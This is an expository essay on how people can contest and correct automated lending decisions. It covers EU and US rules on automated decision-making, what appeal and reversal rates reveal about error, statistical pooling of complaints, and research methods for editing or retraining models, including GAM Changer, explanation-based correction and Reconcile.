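How often reviewers overrule the model is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether they are doing their job. If they never overrule it, they may be rubber-stamping its output, or the model may be very good. A lender could find out by mixing in files with planted errors, such as a misstated income that the attached payslip contradicts. Reviewers who miss most of those errors are probably missing real ones like Rosa's too.

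### The right to a review in law

The main European provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The three exceptions, as listed by Hogan Lovells, are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions permitted by law and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If another law permits the decision, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

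Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer properly considers every application before the lender refuses it, the article doesn't apply, and neither does the right to contest in Article 22(3). Rosa could still demand a copy of her data and have the income corrected, but she would have no general right under the GDPR to make the lender reconsider. The officer's involvement at the start is supposed to protect her instead. Her rights after a refusal therefore depend on how properly the officer considered her application, which is hard for her to observe.

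In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a bank with a woman's score, and the bank had refused her a loan. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid Article 22 by saying that it had decided nothing, while the bank could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated. Under the ruling, a lender doesn't necessarily avoid the rule by buying Rosa's estimate of 0.74 from an agency and having an employee sign the refusal letter.

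In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. It also tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision, a link that Wachter and colleagues had not found in the text of the law in 2017. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Eurofound records that the Amsterdam judges had already refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information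 relevant to explaining its decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a human makes the final decision. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, anyone seriously affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help Rosa if a loan officer made the final decision, but it gives her only an explanation. She would need some other right to make the lender reconsider. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed too, because it relies on the same category of systems but is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties.

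In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would state that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. PPC Land observes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. Britain has already loosened its rules. Mills & Reeve explain that, since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can rely on their legitimate interests to justify many automated decisions, provided they inform people and offer a way to contest the result that includes human review.

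California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. People can generally opt out of the automated process, but a business doesn't have to offer that choice if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's SB 26-189, another law on automated decisions, takes effect the same month.

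### How people judge an appeal

People may value an appeal for its own sake, or only for the chance of a better result. Experiments on this question have had conflicting results. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which people contested a social media platform's content moderation decision. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was, and how much control they felt. None of the several forms of appeal tested improved these ratings compared with having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants complained about the particular decision, but also about automation, inconsistency across the platform and the goal of moderating content. An appeal that can only restore one post does little to address these broader complaints.

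A study of lending had a more favourable result. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a loan approval scenario and varied whether it included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. The option to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. Participants' comments suggested that slower decisions are one reason to be wary of more human involvement.

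This seems to conflict with *What's the Appeal?* (2022), in which Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest process, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of winning and of having their situation properly understood.

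The two results are compatible if people care about a human who listens to them, such as a reviewer who reads Rosa's payslips, and don't care much about one who supervises the system in the background, such as an officer who signs off a batch of refusals. The methods may also explain the difference. Yurrita and colleagues described a procedure to people and asked for ratings, while Lyons and colleagues asked people to weigh procedures against each other, which draws attention to the differences. All three experiments measured opinions, which can't show that a review works, because a lender could satisfy people with a courteous hearing and still get the decision wrong.

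### How often appeals succeed

People who appeal often win. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the American government pays to cover older and disabled people, and doctors often need a plan's approval before treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, analysed insurers' reports to the government and found that the plans wholly or partly refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans at least partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed. About 306,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least in part, and nobody contested the remaining refusals, which numbered more than 2.8 million.

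These figures don't distinguish refusals that involved a learned model from those that didn't, so on their own they provide little evidence about models. A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean that the plan misread the first request, since the doctor may have left out a test result and sent it with the appeal.

European law requires online platforms to run an internal complaint system for decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts, and forbids them from deciding complaints by automation alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in about half of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Platforms must disclose whether they used automation to find or remove each item, so in principle one could compare automated decisions with human ones. But "automated" covers simple filters that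 match known images as well as learned models.

In a 2023 lawsuit, plaintiffs alleged that the insurer UnitedHealth cut off payments too early by using a model called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. They claimed that the model had an error rate of 90%, because more than nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. They also claimed that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denied that it used the model to decide coverage. Even if the plaintiffs' numbers are right, the 90% covers only denials that were appealed, and the error rate among the others could be different.

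### From reversals to an error rate

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and the reviewers, who we assume are always right, reverse 80 of those refusals. Nobody has checked the other 900 refusals, so the error rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were correct, to 98%, if all 900 were wrong.

In general, if a share a of the refused applicants appeal and reviewers reverse a share r of the appeals, the error rate lies between

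ar and 1 − a(1 − r).

If we assume that every reversal corrected an error, this gives a range of about 10% to 98% for the Medicare Advantage figures and 0.18% to 99.98% for the numbers alleged against UnitedHealth. A high reversal rate hardly narrows the range when few people appeal.

The lender can't tell from the appeals alone whether the number of wrong refusals is near the bottom of the range or near the top. It would be near the bottom if, as one might expect, people with a good case were much more likely to appeal. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, and 40% of those applicants appealed, along with 2.5% of the 800 whom the lender rightly refused. There would be 80 good appeals and 20 bad ones. But 900 wrong refusals could produce the same result if only about 9% of the wrongly refused applicants appealed, against 20% of the rest. This might happen if most of the wrongly refused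 didn't know that their files contained mistakes, while people who felt entitled to a loan appealed whatever their records showed.

A random check can help the lender estimate how many refusals were wrong. The lender could pick 100 of the 900 uncontested refusals at random and review them as though the applicants had appealed. If the reviewers found 15 errors, the best estimate would be 135 errors among the 900, and 215 among all 1,000 refusals once the 80 successful appeals are added. Allowing for chance variation in the sample, the error rate among all refusals would probably lie between about 15% and 28%. The extra 100 reviews would therefore shrink the range from 90 percentage points to about 13. The reviewers would still miss some errors because the applicants wouldn't be there to supply evidence. For example, they wouldn't learn about Rosa's winter contract unless the lender contacted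 her.

Appeals also reveal errors mostly in one direction. Applicants complain when a lender wrongly refuses them a loan, but rarely when it wrongly grants one. If the lender retrained its model only on successful appeals, the model would approve more people, whether or not it had been too strict overall.

### Who appeals

Unequal use of appeals can make a fair model unfair in practice. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 200 of the refusals in each group are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused applicants in the first group appeal and win, but only a tenth in the second do, 100 wrong refusals remain in the first group and 180 in the second. Refused applicants in the second group are then almost twice as likely to be left with a wrong refusal.

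The obstacles in the Uber case suggest who ends up in the second group. People need to know they have a right to a review, find the right address, keep asking for missing data and manage without the income or the loan in the meantime. Someone working 60 or 70 hours a week, as Ben Ali sometimes did, has little time for this. An organisation can help by sending the file with the refusal, accepting objections by telephone and letting a union or advice centre appeal on someone's behalf. It can also check a random sample of refusals, as above, and correct the errors it finds without waiting for an appeal.

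### Why the model usually stays the same

A reviewer who rules in Rosa's favor can give her a loan but usually can't change the model. Even if the reviewer could pass on what she learned, many reversals don't reveal a fault in the model. If the reviewer corrects Rosa's income, for example, the model may have handled the old figure correctly. The lender learns something about its model from a reversal only if the data were right and the estimate was still wrong. To collect such cases, reviewers would have to record whether they reversed each decision because of wrong data, missing evidence, or a poor estimate.

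The lender may also find it cheaper to leave the model alone. If each wrongful refusal saves it 100 in administrative costs and each successful appeal costs it 300, it saves money as long as fewer than a third of the wrongly refused applicants appeal successfully. Reversing decisions on appeal then helps only the applicants who persist. Australia's robodebt scheme likewise continued after the tribunal ruled against it.

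The French drivers achieved more by complaining together. The Dutch authority examined the process that had suspended all of them, rather than whether one driver had taken a detour, and it says Uber has since stopped making these decisions automatically. The same complaint had already led to two fines, €10 million over the information Uber gave drivers and €290 million over transfers of their data to the United States. Uber is contesting those fines too.

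### Pooling complaints

Complaints can also be combined statistically. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) ask how a body that receives reports of harm one at a time can detect that a system harms some group more often than others. They treat this as a sequential hypothesis test, which lets the analyst recheck the evidence after every report without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

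Suppose seasonal workers make up 10% of the applicants whom the lender refuses. If they are wrongly refused as often as everybody else, and complain about it as readily, they should send in about 10% of the complaints. An analyst can test this with a series of imaginary bets. The analyst starts with a stake of 1, doubles it whenever a complaint comes from a seasonal worker and multiplies it by 8/9 whenever one comes from somebody else. If the true share is 10%, the stake doesn't grow on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the analyst keeps going, so a stake of 20 is good evidence that seasonal workers send in more than 10% of the complaints. If they send in 30%, the stake takes about 24 complaints to reach 20.

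The analyst usually doesn't know in advance which group to look at. Testing many groups makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance, so each must meet a stricter standard. With 100 groups, which might include combinations such as seasonal workers under 30, the stake for any one of them has to reach 2,000. This would take about 60 complaints instead of 24. Dai and colleagues tested their method on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. In both cases it picked out groups that researchers already knew were suffering more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

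The weak point is the assumption about who complains. A group's complaints depend on how often the system harms its members and also on how readily they report it, both measured against the average for all refused applicants:

share of complaints ÷ share of refusals = (relative rate of harm) × (relative readiness to report).

If seasonal workers send in three times their share of the complaints, the lender may be wronging them three times as often, or they may belong to an active union that encourages everyone to write in. The test can also miss a group that is being harmed, which is more worrying. If a group suffers twice the usual harm but unequal access to appeals makes it half as likely to report that harm, it sends in exactly its share of complaints and the test misses it.

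An analyst can still test for unequal treatment if they can put an upper limit on how much groups differ in their readiness to complain. If seasonal workers are at most twice as ready to complain as the average refused applicant, equal treatment could explain their making up to 20% of the complaints, but not 30%. Testing against 20% narrows the gap, so with 100 groups and bets adjusted to the 20% baseline, the analyst would need about 270 complaints rather than 60. Counting only the complaints that reviewers uphold would remove many unfounded ones, but it would also add any bias the reviewers have. Instead of guessing how readily each group complains when the lender has wronged it, the analyst could estimate this by checking a random sample of uncontested refusals.

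This only works if someone collects the complaints. The lender already has them, but a regulator or a union might be more willing to look for patterns in them, and could combine complaints against several lenders that buy scores from the same agency. Either one would also need to know how many people in each group had applied and been refused, which only the lenders can tell them.

A positive result wouldn't show why seasonal workers fare worse. Their files may go out of date more quickly, the model may underestimate their chances of repaying, or the lender may be counting a late payment in February as a failure to repay. Correcting their files one appeal at a time would fix only the outdated records.

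## Correcting the reasons a model uses

If the pooled complaints show that the lender's model underrates seasonal workers, somebody has to change the model. One way is to correct the faulty reasons behind its estimates. People can do this directly if the model consists of parts they can read and edit. When a model is too complex to edit by hand, people mark a bad reason and a computer retrains the model to rely on it less.

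### Redrawing a curve

A generalized additive model adds up one contribution from each input. For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, it has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here p is the probability of repayment, the x's are inputs such as income, and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a curve fitted to the data and can take almost any shape. The left-hand side, called the log odds, is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows as repayment becomes more likely.

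Rosa's estimate of 0.74 corresponds to log odds of 1.05, and the threshold of 0.8 to 1.39, so she falls short by 0.34. Suppose her occupation contributes −0.5, which she could read directly from the model. If the lender set that contribution to zero, her log odds would rise to 1.55 and her estimate to 0.82. The log odds of every other seasonal worker would also rise by 0.5, so the edit would revise the model rather than just reverse one decision.

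GAM Changer, which Wang, Kale and colleagues describe in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), lets people make such edits in a web browser. Users select a stretch of a curve and can drag or flatten it, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy on a sample of records, for everyone, for the people in the selected stretch, or for a group such as women. It also shows how the people affected by the edit differ from everyone else. Users can undo any edit and record their reasons for it, and must confirm all their edits before saving the model.

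Doctors have used the program on a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia, fitted to data on 14,199 patients. The predicted risk rose with age until about 100, then dropped so sharply that the oldest patients got roughly the same score as people 30 years younger. The drop might come from a few unusual records, or people who live that long might recover unusually well. Without good evidence for the second explanation, the doctors didn't want to risk depriving very old patients of care, so they edited the model to give these patients the same score as slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, and it affected women disproportionately. It caused the model to wrongly class two survivors as likely to die, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

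That is a small loss if the drop is spurious, but the accuracy figure can't settle whether it is, because it was measured on a sample of the same data that produced the drop. The same problem arises with asthma patients. The model predicts a low risk for them because of the earlier care they received, and it would be dangerous for a hospital to use that prediction to decide whom to admit. The doctors deleted the effect of asthma, which they considered a cautious edit because the true risk may well be above average, but the records can't show by how much.

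In *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), the editable model was no less accurate than two opaque models on the same data. Accuracy was measured as how often a model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The editable model scored 0.853, and the opaque models scored 0.850 and 0.845. The opaque models also had the false drop after 100, but it was harder to notice.

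A second medical model predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve had a peak at a body temperature of 96°F, although a child at 96°F is in no more danger than one at 95°F. A physician corrected this by drawing a straight line across the peak. For breathing rate, the physician chose the smallest change that would stop the curve from falling as breathing got faster. The physician rejected a straight line there because it would have erased a plateau typical of asthma and bronchiolitis, which rarely call for sepsis treatment.

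The physician's edit for blood pressure involved a value judgment. Extremely low readings are mostly measurement errors, but the physician wanted the model to treat them as high risk because missing a case of sepsis is worse than raising a false alarm. Wang and colleagues might edit a curve the other way in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. An expert who redraws a curve may be deciding how much each kind of error matters, and another expert with the same medical knowledge could reasonably draw a different curve.

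The same tools make harmful edits easy. If an edit made the pneumonia model wrong about all 28 affected patients, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.56 percentage points, so someone who checked only overall accuracy could miss the damage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't prevent people from introducing bias or deliberately manipulating predictions. Even a well-meant edit can do less than its author expects. After the lender deletes the effect of Rosa's occupation, her uneven monthly income may still lower her score, because the model has a separate curve for it.

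### Marking a reason as wrong

Most complex models have no separate curve for each input. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an early system that sorted email with a model simple enough that users could raise or lower the weight of each word. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposes explanatory interactive learning, an iterative method for correcting models whose weights people can't read.

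1. A computer fits a model to a few labelled examples.
2. It picks an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about.
3. It shows a person the model's prediction and an explanation, such as the words or pixels that mattered most.
4. The person corrects the prediction if it is wrong. If the prediction is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the parts of the explanation that should not have mattered.
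5. The computer refits the model using her answer, and the loop starts again.

When people mark a model's reasons as right or wrong, they catch errors that they would miss by marking only its labels. If a model correctly identifies a husky but relied on the snow in the picture, a person who sees only the label has nothing to correct. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the model had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and 12% when they did not.

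The computer also needs a way to act on the marks. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term measures wrong answers and is small when the model gives the true classes high probabilities. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for that class.

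The second term measures reliance on wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked input j as irrelevant to example n, and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities change when that input changes slightly, and squaring it penalises changes in either direction. If nobody marks anything, every A is 0 and the term disappears. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's parameters, θ, small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

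Suppose a seasonal worker repaid her loan, and the model gives her a 0.74 probability of repaying. Her contribution to the first term is −ln 0.74, or 0.30. For a yes-or-no outcome, the derivative equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log odds. If the slope for seasonal work is −0.5, the derivative is −0.48 × −0.5 = 0.24, and its square is about 0.058. With λ₁ = 5, the penalty is 0.29, about as large as the first term, so training can reduce the loss noticeably by relying less on her occupation. A borrower with an estimate of exactly 0.5 would add no penalty, however much the model relied on occupation. It therefore helps to mark borrowers whose estimates differ from one another.

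Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits. Their network normally identified 96% of new images correctly. They put a small grey square in a corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network learned to use the squares, so it scored 99.6% on the training images and only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and retrained the network, its test accuracy returned to normal.

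Teso and Kersting change the data instead of the loss. Their method, CAIPI, copies the example, keeps its label and replaces each marked part, for instance with a random value. The lender would copy the record of a seasonal worker who repaid, keep the "repaid" label and change the occupation at random. Occupation is unrelated to repayment in these copies, so it becomes less useful for prediction. CAIPI works with any kind of model, while the penalty requires one whose output has derivatives.

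On pictures of clothing with similar grey squares, accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy of each training image. With more copies, it rose above the 85% reached with the penalty. But adding five copies of each image makes the training set six times as large. With people's records, some copies would also describe unlikely applicants, such as a teacher who earns most of her money in summer, and the pattern of income would still reveal the original occupation.

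### When corrections fail

The researchers planted the squares in these experiments, so they knew what to mark. In practice, people can mark only what an explanation shows them. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours and trained a network on both. When they removed the flower measurements from the test data, the network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, which showed that it relied on them. But LIME, which fits a weighted sum near one case, identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so someone using it would have had no reason to mark the flowers.

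Derivatives revealed the problem, but they describe only the effect of small changes. A model's output could be flat around every marked example and still jump between them. This is a particular risk for an input such as seasonal work, which is either 0 or 1. After retraining, the lender should switch that input for a sample of applicants and see whether their estimates still change.

Corrections can also make a model less accurate. Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that a network could sort equally well by the colours of the corners or by the colours in the top row. The network always learned the corner rule unless the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, in which case it learned the top-row rule. With few training examples, though, marking the corners made it less accurate, and when the researchers ruled out both rules, it did no better than chance. A model can stop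 using a reason without losing accuracy if other information predicts the outcome equally well. If seasonal workers do repay late more often, and the lender can't predict this from anything else in the file, removing their occupation will make its predictions worse.

Making λ₁ too large also makes the model's predictions little better than chance, because wrong answers then have little effect on training. The lender can't choose λ₁ just by checking accuracy on its own records, since those records may contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

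Another method helps people who don't know in advance which reasons are wrong. A computer trains one model, marks whatever that model relied on most, and trains another to avoid relying on it. It repeats this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then compares the models. A lender could include borrowers in this comparison, since they might object to reasons that the lender's staff take for granted.

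### Correcting a named concept

It is hard to say whether a single pixel is a good reason for anything. A concept bottleneck model uses larger units that people have named in advance, such as how unstable an applicant's income is. One part of the model estimates these concepts from the raw data x, and another predicts the outcome from the concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), p̂ = h(ĉ).

A person can therefore overwrite a concept and see how the prediction changes. Suppose the model rates the instability of Rosa's income at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates her log odds of repaying as 1.77 − 0.8 × instability, where 1.77 covers everything else. Her estimated chance of repaying is 0.74. She shows a loan officer her contract for winter work, he lowers the instability to 0.3, and the estimate rises to 0.82. With the lender's ordinary model, she could only argue about how much the contract should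 count. The officer still has to judge whether 0.3 is right, but the model calculates how that change affects her estimated chance of repaying.

Overwriting the concept corrects only Rosa's case, and the next hotel worker with similar data will still get 0.9. If the model overrates instability for many people, the lender can refit g with the corrected values. If instability counts for too much, the lender can change its weight of 0.8 in h. Teso and colleagues also list methods that let a person correct which concepts a model relies on and then retrain the model with an added loss term.

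These models require the lender to choose the concepts and usually to pay people to label them in many past records, and an objection that fits none of the concepts can't change the prediction. The concepts' names can also be misleading. If the lender trains both parts together, the number called income instability may come to reflect late payments as well. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.3 would then remove part of the penalty for late payments, and Rosa's new estimate would be too high. The lender could detect this by checking whether borrowers with corrected concepts repay as often as the model predicts.

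### How well people correct explanations

Experiments on these methods often simulate the person who corrects the model. Teso and Kersting, for example, assumed that every correction was right and complete. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested 713 people on such corrections. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box where a fictitious model had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. On average, their final boxes covered 75% to 78% of the face.

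People placed the boxes less accurately when the model was wrong. In the first of the two experiments, the boxes covered 80% of the face when the model had placed them correctly and 69% when it had not. Part of this gap may be mechanical, because confirming a correct box gives a perfect score and dragging one rarely does. The order in which people saw right and wrong boxes had only small effects on their corrections, although earlier research had raised concerns about it. Finding a face is also easier than most judgments people would have to make in a dispute. Whether seasonal work is a good reason to refuse a loan, for example, can't be checked against a known correct answer.

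Corrections can also feel more successful than they are. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, a 2025 study, 20 people taught a system by demonstrating an activity and describing it aloud, then corrected what it had learned, usually only once. Eighteen found correction easy. The programs became 16.68% more complete on average, but the 6.87% gain in correctness could have been due to chance.

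Giving corrections may change how people see a system. In a face-finding experiment reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people either redrew wrong boxes or only said whether each result was right. Those who redrew boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in trust or in their estimates of its accuracy. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that giving corrections lowers trust when there is an objectively right answer, but not when the feedback is partly a matter of opinion.

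The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages by subject. Some participants changed its list of the five most relevant words, and this had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Choosing relevant words is more a matter of opinion than the task in the first experiment, which may explain the different result. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and Honeycutt and colleagues didn't vary subjectivity separately.

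In all three experiments, people misjudged whether the system was changing. The system never used their feedback, and its accuracy stayed at 80%, but participants thought the face finder was getting worse and the text program was getting better. If Rosa marks her occupation as a bad reason, she can't rely on her impression of later decisions to tell whether the lender acted on it. She needs to see estimates for the same applicants before and after the change.

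### When two experts want opposite edits

According to one of the design principles Teso and colleagues list, a system that lets people correct a model's reasons should always honour their feedback. An email program can do this if its owner is the only person using the model, but a lender with one model can't do it for two people who want opposite things.

Wang and colleagues observed such a disagreement when they asked seven data scientists, four of them in finance, to try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment, but they were probably sympathetic to it because the researchers had recruited them through a website for users of such models. Most already changed their models at work by other means, such as removing inputs or retraining. Two had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants.

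One curve showed how an applicant's debts, as a share of income, affected the score. The score rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, levelled off, and fell from 8% to 40%, so people with no debt scored worse than people with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of them raised the low scores anyway. One argued that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would capture inexperience. The other didn't want people to lose points for having no debt. A third participant kept the trend and smoothed out small bumps, and a fourth was uncomfortable about raising the scores without asking finance experts.

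GAM Changer can record all these edits, but it has no way to determine which is right, and a saved model has only one curve for each input. Averaging the curves may not produce a compromise. Suppose an applicant with no debt has log odds of 1.25, an estimate of 0.78. One expert wants to leave the curve alone, and another wants to raise it by 0.2, which would raise her estimate to 0.81 and get her the loan. If they agree on 0.1, her estimate rises to 0.79 and the lender still refuses her.

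It helps to ask each expert for a reason. The argument about open accounts is factual. If the number of accounts was already an input, the fitting process adjusted for it, and applicants with no debt still got low scores. This counts against raising their scores, although the fit may have divided the effect between related inputs somewhat arbitrarily. The lender could check whether applicants with no debt repay as often as others with the same number of accounts.

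Not wanting to punish people for having no debt is a goal objection, and it could hold even if they do repay less often. But raising the curve would then give an estimate of 0.81 to people who repay 78% of the time, which would mislead anyone who used the estimate for something else, such as setting interest rates. The lender could instead leave the curve alone and lower the threshold for applicants with no debt to about 0.77, which would approve the same people and keep the estimates accurate.

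## Proving a model wrong with data

Experts who disagree about whether applicants without debt are a worse risk can look up how such applicants repaid. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this kind of check into a general procedure called Reconcile. Someone who thinks the lender's model is wrong builds a rival model, and both sides check the two models against recorded outcomes wherever the models' estimates differ.

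Testing a model's estimates against outcomes requires a group, because nobody can observe one person's probability of repaying. Rosa will either repay a loan or not, and either result is compatible with an estimate of 0.74. But if a model gives 2,000 people an estimate of 0.70, about 1,400 of them should repay. If 1,720 do, the model is wrong about the group, even though nobody can say which individual estimates are wrong.

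### Comparing two models

The two sides first choose two numbers, ε and α. Estimates that differ by more than ε count as a disagreement, and α is the share of people on whom the two sides are willing to leave a disagreement unresolved. They then follow these steps.

1. Find everyone on whom the models disagree. If these people make up less than α of the total, stop.
2. Split them into those whom the lender's model rates higher and those whom the challenger's model rates higher.
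3. In each of these two groups, compare the average outcome with each model's average estimate.
4. Pick the group and the model for which the group's share of all people, times the square of the gap, is largest. Add the gap to that model's estimate for everyone in the group.
5. Go back to step 1 with the altered model.

Without the split in step 2, opposite differences could cancel out. If the challenger rated half of the disputed applicants 0.2 higher than the lender did and the other half 0.2 lower, both models would have the same average rating, and comparing it with the average outcome wouldn't show which model was more accurate.

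Suppose a seasonal workers' union builds the challenger. The union and the lender agree to test both models on 10,000 past applicants who all received loans. Neither side used these applicants' records to fit its model, because a model often closely matches the records it was trained on, including their chance patterns. They set ε at 0.1 and α at 0.05. The models disagree on 2,000 applicants, to whom the lender's model assigns 0.70 and the union's assigns 0.90.

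Of these applicants, 1,720 repaid, a rate of 0.86. The lender's model is off by 0.16 and the union's by 0.04. With 2,000 people, chance would rarely move the observed rate by more than about 0.015, so both models are wrong about this group. The lender adds 0.16 to its estimates for the group, which brings them to 0.86. The models now differ by only 0.04, and the procedure stops.

The lender's threshold is 0.8, so these applicants fail at 0.70 and pass at 0.86, as will future applicants like them. The union has won a revision of the model, which no single appeal could have achieved. If the lender's estimates had varied around an average of 0.70, each would have risen by 0.16. Rosa's estimate would have risen from 0.74 to 0.90, but an applicant with an estimate of 0.60 would have reached only 0.76, and the lender would still have refused her.

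### Why each shift helps and the process ends

Reconcile measures accuracy by squared error. Let f be the model's estimate of the probability that a person will repay, and let y be 1 if she repays and 0 if she doesn't. Her squared error is (f − y)², and the average over everyone is the model's squared error, which statisticians call the Brier score. On average, no model has a lower squared error than one that gives each person's true probability.

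Let Δ be the group's average outcome minus the model's average estimate for the group. When the model's estimate for a person in the group changes from f to f + Δ, her squared error falls by

(f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ².

The reduction in squared error can be negative for one person, but the average of y − f over the whole group is Δ, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Predictions for everyone else stay the same, so if the group makes up a share μ of all people, the model's overall squared error falls by μΔ². The lender's shift lowers it by 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.00512.

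The process has to end because every shift achieves a minimum reduction. As long as the models disagree on at least a share α of people, one of the two groups in step 2 contains at least α/2 of all people. The models' average estimates for that group differ by more than ε, so the average outcome can't be within ε/2 of both. At least one model is off by ε/2 or more, and correcting it lowers its squared error by at least

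(α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8.

Roth and colleagues round each shift to a fixed grid, which helps them extend their results from a sample to the wider population. Rounding can cost up to half of the reduction, leaving αε²/16. Squared error can't go below zero, so if the models start with errors B₁ and B₂, the number of rounds T satisfies

T ≤ (B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²).

With the lender's and the union's settings and starting errors of 0.15 each, the limit is 9,600 rounds, although they needed only one.

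The amount of fresh data needed to guarantee agreement in the wider population doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows as 1/(α³ε²), which is 800,000 here before multiplying by a constant. That figure covers the worst case over many rounds, and a single comparison, such as one on 2,000 people, needs far less data.

### Agreement without truth

When the process ends, the models' predictions are nearly the same for almost everyone, but both models may be wrong. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is a half every day. In the other, God chose half the days at random in advance and made it rain on those days and no others. The weather records would look the same in both worlds, so they can't refute a forecaster who always gives a half. She would have to give up that forecast, though, if someone else predicted new days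 more accurately.

The 2,000 applicants could differ in a similar way. Suppose half of them have contracts for winter work and repay 95% of the time, while the other half repay 77% of the time. Raising the estimate from 0.70 to 0.86 makes it much more accurate for the first half. For the second half it becomes slightly less accurate, going from 0.07 too low to 0.09 too high, and the lender now approves people it should refuse under its own rule. The union's model doesn't reveal this because it treats the two halves alike. Somebody would have to bring a third model that distinguishes them.

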